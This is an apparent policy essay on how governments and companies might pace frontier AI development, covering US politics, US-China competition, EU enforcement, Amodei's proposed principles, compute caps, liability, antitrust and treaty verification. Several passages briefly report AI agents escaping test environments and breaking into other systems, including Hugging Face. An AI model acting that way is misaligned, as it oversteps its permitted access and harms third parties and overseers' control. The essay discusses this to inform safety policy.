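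Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes a divided and inactive Congress, and thinks major safety legislation is unlikely before a major incident. If that is right, any such legislation would probably be a response to harm that had already happened rather than to an early warning.

Politicians respond faster when voters already feel the harm. Superville and Tang report that candidates from both parties are distancing themselves from data centres, which people blame for rising electricity bills and the loss of farmland and water. Trump has kept supporting them. Limiting the construction of data centres could slow AI down as a side effect of local politics, but it wouldn't make any particular model safer.

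With Congress deadlocked, California and New York have acted first, requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Some in Washington have tried to stop states from regulating AI, partly by arguing that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back in competition with China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026, when Amodei was arguing that a future federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas. A federal law that overrode state laws could protect the public better or worse than they did, depending on whether it contained strong rules.

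### The Pentagon punishes a limit

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It based the second refusal on a warning that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law behind that label is about suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on military systems, but the Pentagon applied it to an American company that wanted to limit how the military used its models.

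The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. But it could have acted on that by buying from another company. The label does more damage to Anthropic because it can also scare off other customers. A federal appeals panel upheld the label in September, and it remains in place while Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case.

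The earlier game shows how such a penalty can discourage caution in general. When a lone racer took 60% of the prize and the risks were low, pausing was the best choice whatever the rival did. If the government imposes a fairly small fine of 10 points for pausing, racing becomes the best choice in both cases. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 40 points and racing yields 44. If the rival races, pausing yields 16 and racing yields 20.

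The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic's limits concerned how people used its models, not how fast it built them. The company has also kept its limits without losing its investors. But Google and OpenAI stood to gain from its refusal, and a less profitable company might have dropped its limits.

### How much time could the American lead buy?

The argument about China depends a good deal on how far behind it is. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap has varied, and public models don't show all of it, because the leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

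Suppose the lead is seven months and Chinese developers continue at their present speed. If American developers stopped completely, China would catch up in seven months. If they dropped to half speed, the lead would last fourteen months, but they would make only seven months' worth of progress in that time. However gradual, a slowdown by the United States alone can delay the date when somebody first reaches a given level of capability by at most seven months.

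Amodei wants an extra year or two. He also writes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, so a slowdown confined to democracies can last only as long as their lead. On these numbers, domestic rules alone can't give him the extra year. China would also have to slow down, either by agreement or because it ran short of chips. He wants both, but Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, complains that the second essay gives little space to international coordination, as if a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small.

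Lifland thinks that getting the risk that low would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an international deal is probably necessary. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

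The weakness of this plan is that pausing research during talks would use up the United States' lead. If China refused after seven months of negotiations, the United States would have no margin left to go slowly. China would also have a reason to drag the talks out. But an offer from a country that has already stopped is more credible because it is harder to dismiss as a trick, although Soviet leaders would probably have dismissed one anyway in 1949.

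These two disagree mainly about how long safety research needs, and neither can prove his estimate. Mowshowitz is frustrated that Amodei's essays assert, more than argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The AI Futures Project's estimate of "many years" is also a judgement.

Others reject any slowdown. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) says Trump's instincts on this are correct. How much a slowdown would help China depends on its length. By Lifland's estimates, a 14-day waiting period adopted by every American developer would use up at most about a seventh of a seven-month lead, while one of 60 to 90 days would use up roughly 30% to 70% of it. So the objection is weak against what Anthropic is doing now, but considerably stronger against what Amodei wants the law to require.

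The objection also assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. Chinese developers learn from American ones, and can train their models partly on the outputs of American models. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy, so the gap closes more slowly than it would if China kept its pace. Herbert York made a similar point about the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952.

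It is also unclear what China would win. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy, engineers and alliances should count for so little. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh them, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. If a lead would bring less power than governments fear, as he suggests, the race between countries looks more like the game in which pausing was best. But a government that isn't sure may still plan for the worst case, as McNamara did with missiles.

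### What China has done

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some ways. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow government rules on what it produces, and many must register their services. These rules are largely about political content and public order, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would hold back a powerful model for safety. China has also been fairly willing to sign international statements. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. But neither that endorsement nor China's proposal that year for a world organisation on AI cooperation required much sacrifice.

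At the end of September 2026, the White House announced after a state visit to Washington that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi Jinping said that the technology must develop under human control. Beijing did not immediately comment. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

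The channel doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could still be useful. After Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI took five days to say that the agents were its own. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether the US government was behind it. A hotline could shorten the wait, though not by much if the company hasn't noticed the attack, as OpenAI hadn't for the first three days. Amodei welcomed the channel as a step towards further cooperation. The channel would be more relevant to pacing if the two countries also used it to tell each other what their developers were doing.

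Chip controls could do more to let American developers slow down without losing their lead. If China's progress slowed to half its present speed, American developers could halve theirs and stay just as far ahead. A year's worth of progress would then take two years, which is the lower end of what Amodei wants. The licence rule of November 19 is meant to close a gap in the older controls, which let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. *The Business Times*, a Singapore newspaper, cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

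That estimate covers one company in the worst case. The government may grant licences, and Chinese developers may find more efficient methods or make better chips of their own. In early December Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in the defence bill.

The chip controls support pacing only if the United States slows down as well. Otherwise they just increase its lead. The Chinese government may not be able to tell the two policies apart at first, because both begin with the United States cutting off chips. This makes an agreement harder to reach, although the United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for restraint it could verify. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while seeking coordination, which would rule out that offer. He can fairly reply that Chinese developers might use the extra chips to catch up and then leave the agreement.

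### The European Union starts to enforce

The European Union has powers over frontier developers that the US government lacks. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' sales. At Anthropic's sales rate from July to September, that would be roughly $2 billion. A company might decide to pay the fine if it expected to lose the lead by delaying a month. Losing access to European customers would be a much stronger threat, but the Commission might hesitate to use it because European businesses would lose the models too.

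The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, European law, like the American review, would apply only once a company was ready to sell something, and would miss the kind of work that produced the clearest warnings of 2026.

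Fear of falling behind has influenced Europe as well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months, as part of a drive to simplify regulation and help European companies compete. But the EU's powers over general-purpose models took effect on time. One explanation is that Europe took the greater danger more seriously. Another is that the postponed rules would burden many European businesses, while the most capable general-purpose models are nearly all American. The EU has less of a competitive advantage to protect in those models, so it has less to lose than Washington does by acting on warnings about them.

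Regulators can also more easily open an investigation into a company that admits its mistakes. Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models and published what it found. If that leads mainly to legal trouble, while companies that never looked are left alone, other developers will have a reason not to look. The Commission could reduce this problem by treating honest disclosure leniently and asking every developer the same questions.

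### Who stayed out of Paris

On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France and Canada were among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, the technology news site The Next Web reported. Google and Meta had accepted outside auditors in the White House accord six weeks earlier, so the prospect of outside testing probably didn't put them off. They may have objected to other parts, or preferred not to join an initiative their own government hadn't joined. The absence of the two countries matters more, because nearly all of the most capable models come from them. The six governments that signed gave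 up very little, and most countries have no leading developer to hold back.

On November 23, 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He can't make the United States or China agree to one, and both have a veto in the Security Council. Amodei had warned in September that a swarm of agents able to take over much of the internet could be 6 to 12 months away. Even the later date is about two months before the framework is due.

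## What would make these actors adopt safeguards?

In the original version of the two-developer game, with risks of 10% and 20%, a developer gains 30 more by racing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. It will slow down only if that advantage is eliminated. A government can do this by charging developers for racing, banning all of them from racing, letting rivals agree to slow down, or reducing the reward for coming first. If the rival is abroad, the government may also need an agreement with another government.

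### Fines, lawsuits and insurance

If a penalty is sure to be imposed, any amount above 30 makes pausing the best choice whatever the rival does. If regulators catch only half of violations, the penalty has to exceed 60, and if they catch nine in ten, about 33. Better auditing can therefore make up for smaller fines. At the higher risks of 30% and 40%, a developer gains only 20 by joining a rival that races, so a penalty of 25 that was too small before the warning would be enough after it, as long as both developers believed the warning.

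Real fines are probably much too small. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic proposed in June that civil penalties should depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. The European Union's maximum of 3% of revenue would cost Anthropic roughly $2 billion. If leadership in AI were worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value when it went public, a penalty of 30% of the prize would be $450 billion. The prize may be worth far less. A regulator can also fine a company more than once, but escalating fines work better in a long contest than in a short one. If the first fine is 10 and each later one doubles, the first two violations are still profitable, and the race may be over by the third.

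Liability differs because a company pays only after it has done harm. In the game, each racing developer adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. For the threat of a lawsuit to be worth 30, the developer would have to owe more than 300 after a disaster, on top of the 100 it loses anyway, and it probably wouldn't have that much left.

Compulsory insurance could solve part of this problem. An insurer that has to cover a 10% chance of paying 300 will charge at least 30 in advance, so the developer pays while it is still deciding how fast to go. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the developer and charge it less if its safeguards are good, as the insurers of American nuclear reactors do.

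But insurers have been backing away from AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for much of the American industry, has offered clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI harms from general liability cover. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions. These mostly concern businesses that use AI, and insurers worry partly that a single faulty model could lead to thousands of claims at once. A frontier developer is even harder to insure, as Anthropic conceded when it told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to do so. If no insurer will sell the cover, a law requiring it amounts to a ban. A government could act as the insurer of last resort, but a developer that expects the public to pay has less reason to be careful.

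Choi and colleagues argue that a company should pay for only part of the harm its products cause, because it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose customers gain $2 for every $1 the company earns in profit. The company then receives a third of the total benefit and should pay for a third of the total harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back products that were worth the risk. Its liability should still increase with the expected damage.

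In Choi and colleagues' model, even a perfectly chosen level of liability wouldn't end the race. Firms would choose what is best for society if they decided together, but firms deciding separately could still release products too early to win customers from each other. Choi and colleagues therefore want governments to reduce the reward for being first, and to regulate directly where they can't reduce it.

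Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he says companies should pay for harm when they fail to take "reasonable care". Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what other companies do, so the standard falls when companies compete by cutting safeguards. But courts can set a higher standard than the industry's. In 1932 an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, although few tugs carried them, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough, since it does nothing about a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

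### Amodei's five principles

If a law binds every developer, the government doesn't have to set the penalty exactly right, as long as it can enforce the law. Both developers in the game then get 50 instead of 20. Amodei's essay of November 30 sets out five principles for such a law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Companies assess the dangers each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, including the risks from poor alignment, monitoring and security. They publicly disclose serious incidents.
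2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Companies give embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
4. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency can lengthen this waiting period substantially.
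5. An agency blocks the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

Together, the second and fifth principles come close to what the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls "a license to train". They would also cover the period before release, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The White House's voluntary review does not cover that period. OpenAI published its own essay the same day, but Parekh notes that the essay named no enforcer.

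*Frontier AI Framework*, an August proposal from ARI (2026), an advocacy group, would also leave all binding consequences to the government, though accredited private firms might help with the checking. Developers would file confidential reports every three months on how far they had automated AI research, and report any major change within four business days. The reports would give officials an early view of recursive self-improvement. They wouldn't have helped much at OpenAI last summer, because its managers hadn't pieced together what was happening and so couldn't have reported it.

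Some critics find the principles too weak. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports the first three. He would rather give the government power to block models than trust companies to weigh the risks to the public. But he thinks the wait is too short, the fifth principle is the wrong kind of limit, and the plan relies too little on other countries.

Others think any such plan goes too far. Parekh recalls that when Amodei first called for pacing in September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and Washington called the idea a hoax. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more sympathetic to pacing but says nobody knows what it means in practice. He expects governments to try it soon, and fears they will adopt a bad method if a good one hasn't been worked out. The power to stop a training run would also be easy to misuse. An administration that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain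 risk in a dispute over military contracts might use safety as a pretext to block a company it disliked. Amodei asks for a well-defined procedure to prevent this, but it would help only to the extent that courts enforced it.

The remaining complaint is that the plan benefits its author. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed to slow down, and was reportedly preparing to tell investors about a market worth $30 trillion. He doesn't think the industry should police itself. The November principles partly address this objection by giving the decisions to public agencies. Whether they protect Anthropic's lead depends on their wording. A waiting period for every strong model tends to keep the companies in their present order. If it covers only models that advance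 the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day version does, the leader has to wait while the others catch up.

Companies' private actions are also evidence of what they want. In October somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because the ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that a company that circulates a bill shows what it will settle for.

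The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research group, made a similar complaint about the framework for legislation that OpenAI published in June. It found that OpenAI had specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure danger, define thresholds or choose assessors. Anthropic was also willing at first to let federal law override state laws, if Congress passed something at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal, but by November Amodei wanted states to keep most of their freedom.

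### A waiting period, a cap or a test of safety

The AI Futures Project estimates that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay one of its two milestones by about 2 months and the other by 3.5 to 5 months. Both delays are less than half of even the single extra year that Amodei hopes for. Lifland's group has suggested longer waits of six or nine months.

A rule that made every company wait would still be worth more than the same delay at one company, because no company would fall behind its rivals by waiting. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The day before he announced the delay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap.

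A compute cap limits the computing power that developers use to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping this use at 15% of each company's computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay by about a year the rapid acceleration that recursive self-improvement could bring. They published quickly and say they aren't confident in the details.

A different model gives a smaller figure. In Gan's scenario, cutting capability research from 50% of computing power to 25% adds only about four months to an 18-month race, because doubling research computing doesn't double the speed of research and companies keep installing chips while they wait. By the same formula, a 15% cap adds about seven months, so only a severe cap would lengthen the race much.

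The companies could use the chips freed from capability research to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. That would suit a company like Anthropic, which must pay for its chips whether or not it trains new models on them, although it would need enough customer demand to keep them in use.

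*How to pace the US frontier*, an August proposal by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), goes further, with at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. A company might try to get around this by labelling capability research as "safety", but the proposal would require it to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so it would gain little from doing so.

A general limit on computing power might do harm. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that when only a few firms are racing, giving them more resources can make the race safer because they spend some of those resources on safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. This is an argument for limiting only capability research. Requiring more safety research isn't enough by itself. In Gan's main scenario, raising every developer's safety research from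 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to about 4%.

Amodei considered compute caps in September but now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer, not just for delaying them. The AI Futures Project disagrees. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, likens limits tied to safety evidence to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver can see the edge, the brakes may be weaker than expected.

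Westover mainly argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe. An assessor would have to rely on judgement, under pressure from a company with billions at stake, and could end up approving dangerous models. Regulators could also favour some companies over others. A cap is cruder, but an auditor can measure it. A developer that slows down now is also easier to believe than one that promises to stop later, which matters if its rivals are waiting to see who moves first.

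A good reply is that a cap treats a careful company and a reckless one alike, and stays in force even if researchers solve the problem it was meant to give them time for. Lifland and colleagues themselves called a limit on risk, judged by outside assessors, their best guess at the ideal system. Their example was a risk of existential catastrophe below 1% a month, which would still allow about 11% over a year. Both sides would like to regulate risk directly if somebody could measure it. Because the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 were ambiguous, Westover has the better case for the next year or so.

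### What a delay would cost

Delaying AI also delays whatever good it would do. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With roughly 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent all deaths, the delay would have to cut the chance by more than 0.75 points. These are small reductions compared with the risks that Amodei and Hubinger talk about.

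The calculation changes if a pause might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI's progress depends on huge investment, which a pause would scare away. If a one-year pause had a 10% chance of lasting another 100 years, the average delay would be 11 years. The cut in risk needed to justify the pause would then rise to about 0.8 percentage points if AI prevents a tenth of deaths, or 8 points if it prevents all of them. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks such a long stop is unlikely, because people probably wouldn't forget about a technology that valuable. She considers too much regulation a far smaller danger than too little.

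The argument about investment is much stronger against a halt than against a cap, because under a cap companies keep selling their existing models and investors keep earning something. A delay can also bring benefits. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic says postponing its next pretraining run helped it move people to security work, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

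The harm to competition may be harder to avoid. Licences and audits are cheaper for a company with thousands of staff than for a new one. In Bueno de Mesquita's model this is partly an advantage, because firms race less hard when there are fewer of them, and co-author Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. But two or three protected companies could charge high prices and gain much political power, and the model isn't designed to account for either. Amodei proposes restricting the law to companies at the frontier, which would spare small firms until they became good enough to challenge the leaders.

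### Letting rivals agree

At the higher levels of risk in the game, developers keep to a joint pause if they have agreed on it and trust each other, but such an agreement may be illegal.

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to hold back their products is close to the classic offence. Good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court did not accept this as a justification for restricting competition.

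Judges have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, and the public breathed dirtier air as a result. An antitrust exemption for AI companies would have to allow agreements to delay dangerous capabilities without also allowing agreements on prices, wages or weaker safeguards.

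Congress could exempt safety agreements between AI companies from antitrust law. Without an exemption, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. European law exempts agreements whose benefits reach consumers and outweigh the harm to competition. A waiting period required by law avoids most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a deal with each other. A company can also act alone and announce it, as Anthropic did with its 14 days. The shared limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed would be riskier if companies adopted them without the government.

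The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July would raise fewer problems under competition law, since companies would agree on how to test models and not on how fast to build them. A 2004 American law also limits the damages standards bodies can face. Common tests would also make it harder for a company to dismiss a rival's alarming result as an artefact of the rival's methods.

A standards body that depends on its members may set standards they can all meet easily. It also has no obvious way to deal with a member that releases a model after it fails a test. The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, could rely on insurers and a regulator with the power to close plants. Hassabis's standards body would probably need something similar, such as a law forbidding the release of models that hadn't passed.

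### Making first place worth less

In the game, pausing is the best choice if a developer that races alone has to leave more than a third of the prize to the one that paused. Companies could arrange this by owning shares in one another, pooling profits above some level, or promising each other access to their best models. Competition authorities might well object to the first two.

Sharing the winner's profits would do more to slow the race if the money went to the rival rather than the public. In 2020 researchers at Oxford proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. This would spread the gains from AI more fairly, but the loser of the race would still get nothing. In the game, the public's share of the prize would have to exceed 75% before pausing became the best choice, compared with a third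 when the rival receives it.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and help it. A developer that expected to share in its rival's success this way would have much less to fear from losing. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and no company has yet asked it to keep the promise.

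Sharing discoveries would have a more powerful effect, at least in theory. Gan considers a world in which every developer publishes its findings about capabilities immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so the race disappears. Each company's research also advances all the others, so each has to consider all of the danger its own research creates. The developers then slow to the pace a common rule would set, without any rule on speed. Choi and colleagues reach a similar but milder conclusion, recommending public support for open models, which would give customers an alternative to the leader's product, and more computing power for university researchers.

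Real open models don't produce this effect because they come out late and companies keep much of their research private. Publishing also gives findings to foreign rivals and criminals, and nobody can recall an open model. Sharing access through a company's own servers is safer because the company can watch for misuse and switch the model off, but it can also cut off a customer who becomes a competitor.

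A public project might also ease the competitive pressure. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors suggest that a government-backed developer built for safety rather than speed could encourage private companies to be more careful, and UChicago News mentions that Switzerland is working on something similar. The project would need enough computing power to compete seriously, and a government afraid of China might then be tempted to use it to race.

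### Rivals in other countries

Unless China slows down as well, the delay caused by a domestic measure has to be shorter than the American lead. The table uses Epoch AI's January estimate of that lead, which is about seven months.

| Measure | Would it work if rivals abroad did nothing? |
|---|---|
| Better security against theft | Yes, and it would help preserve the lead |
| Fines, liability and insurance | Yes against break-ins and similar harm; against racing, only for as long as the lead lasts |
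| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Probably, though it would use up much of the lead |
| Compute cap that delays AI by a year | Not for the full year |
| Agreement between American companies | Only for as long as the lead lasts |
| Publishing all findings | No, because foreign rivals would get them too |

These limits are somewhat pessimistic, because a domestic slowdown would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy and, as Lifland and colleagues add, less to steal. Dean and Larsen still don't expect a year to be enough, and would use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

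A treaty could most easily limit things that are large and hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of advanced chips, which use as much electricity as a town and give off heat that satellites can detect. Only a few factories can make the best chips. Each side could count chips as they left the factory, inspect the data centres that held them, and monitor the power supply to see whether they were running. Amodei supports the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require exported chips to include technology that verifies their location. The bill is meant to catch smugglers, but a treaty could use the same technology.

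Power meters can't show what the chips are doing. A data centre may look the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or improving the next model, and a waiting period or a compute cap depends on telling the two apart. Auditors could use Dean and Larsen's logs to do that inside one country, where they have legal access. Between rival countries, inspectors would be reading records full of trade secrets and perhaps military secrets.

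The United States and the Soviet Union once accepted inspections nearly as intrusive as those an AI treaty might require. Under a 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They checked what left each factory without reading the designs of the missiles the treaty still allowed. An AI treaty could follow this approach by counting chips and setting some aside for agreed uses, so that inspectors would need to see less of the work.

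Each country would also need a way to respond to cheating. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests restricting trade. Threats to do that are more credible than threats of war, because governments often restrict trade. But China would also want a reward for complying, and the obvious one is access to chips, which Amodei wants to withhold.

If a few researchers worked out a better training method on a small number of chips, no inspector could find it. A treaty would have to tolerate some cheating, so it matters how much a cheat could gain. York asked the same question about the hydrogen bomb. By Gan's formula, a country that secretly spent 25% of its computing power on capability research, when the limit was 15%, would finish the race in about 22 months instead of 25. York could accept a longer lag because bombs took years to stockpile. A new AI model can run on thousands of computers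 the day it is finished, so three months might matter more.
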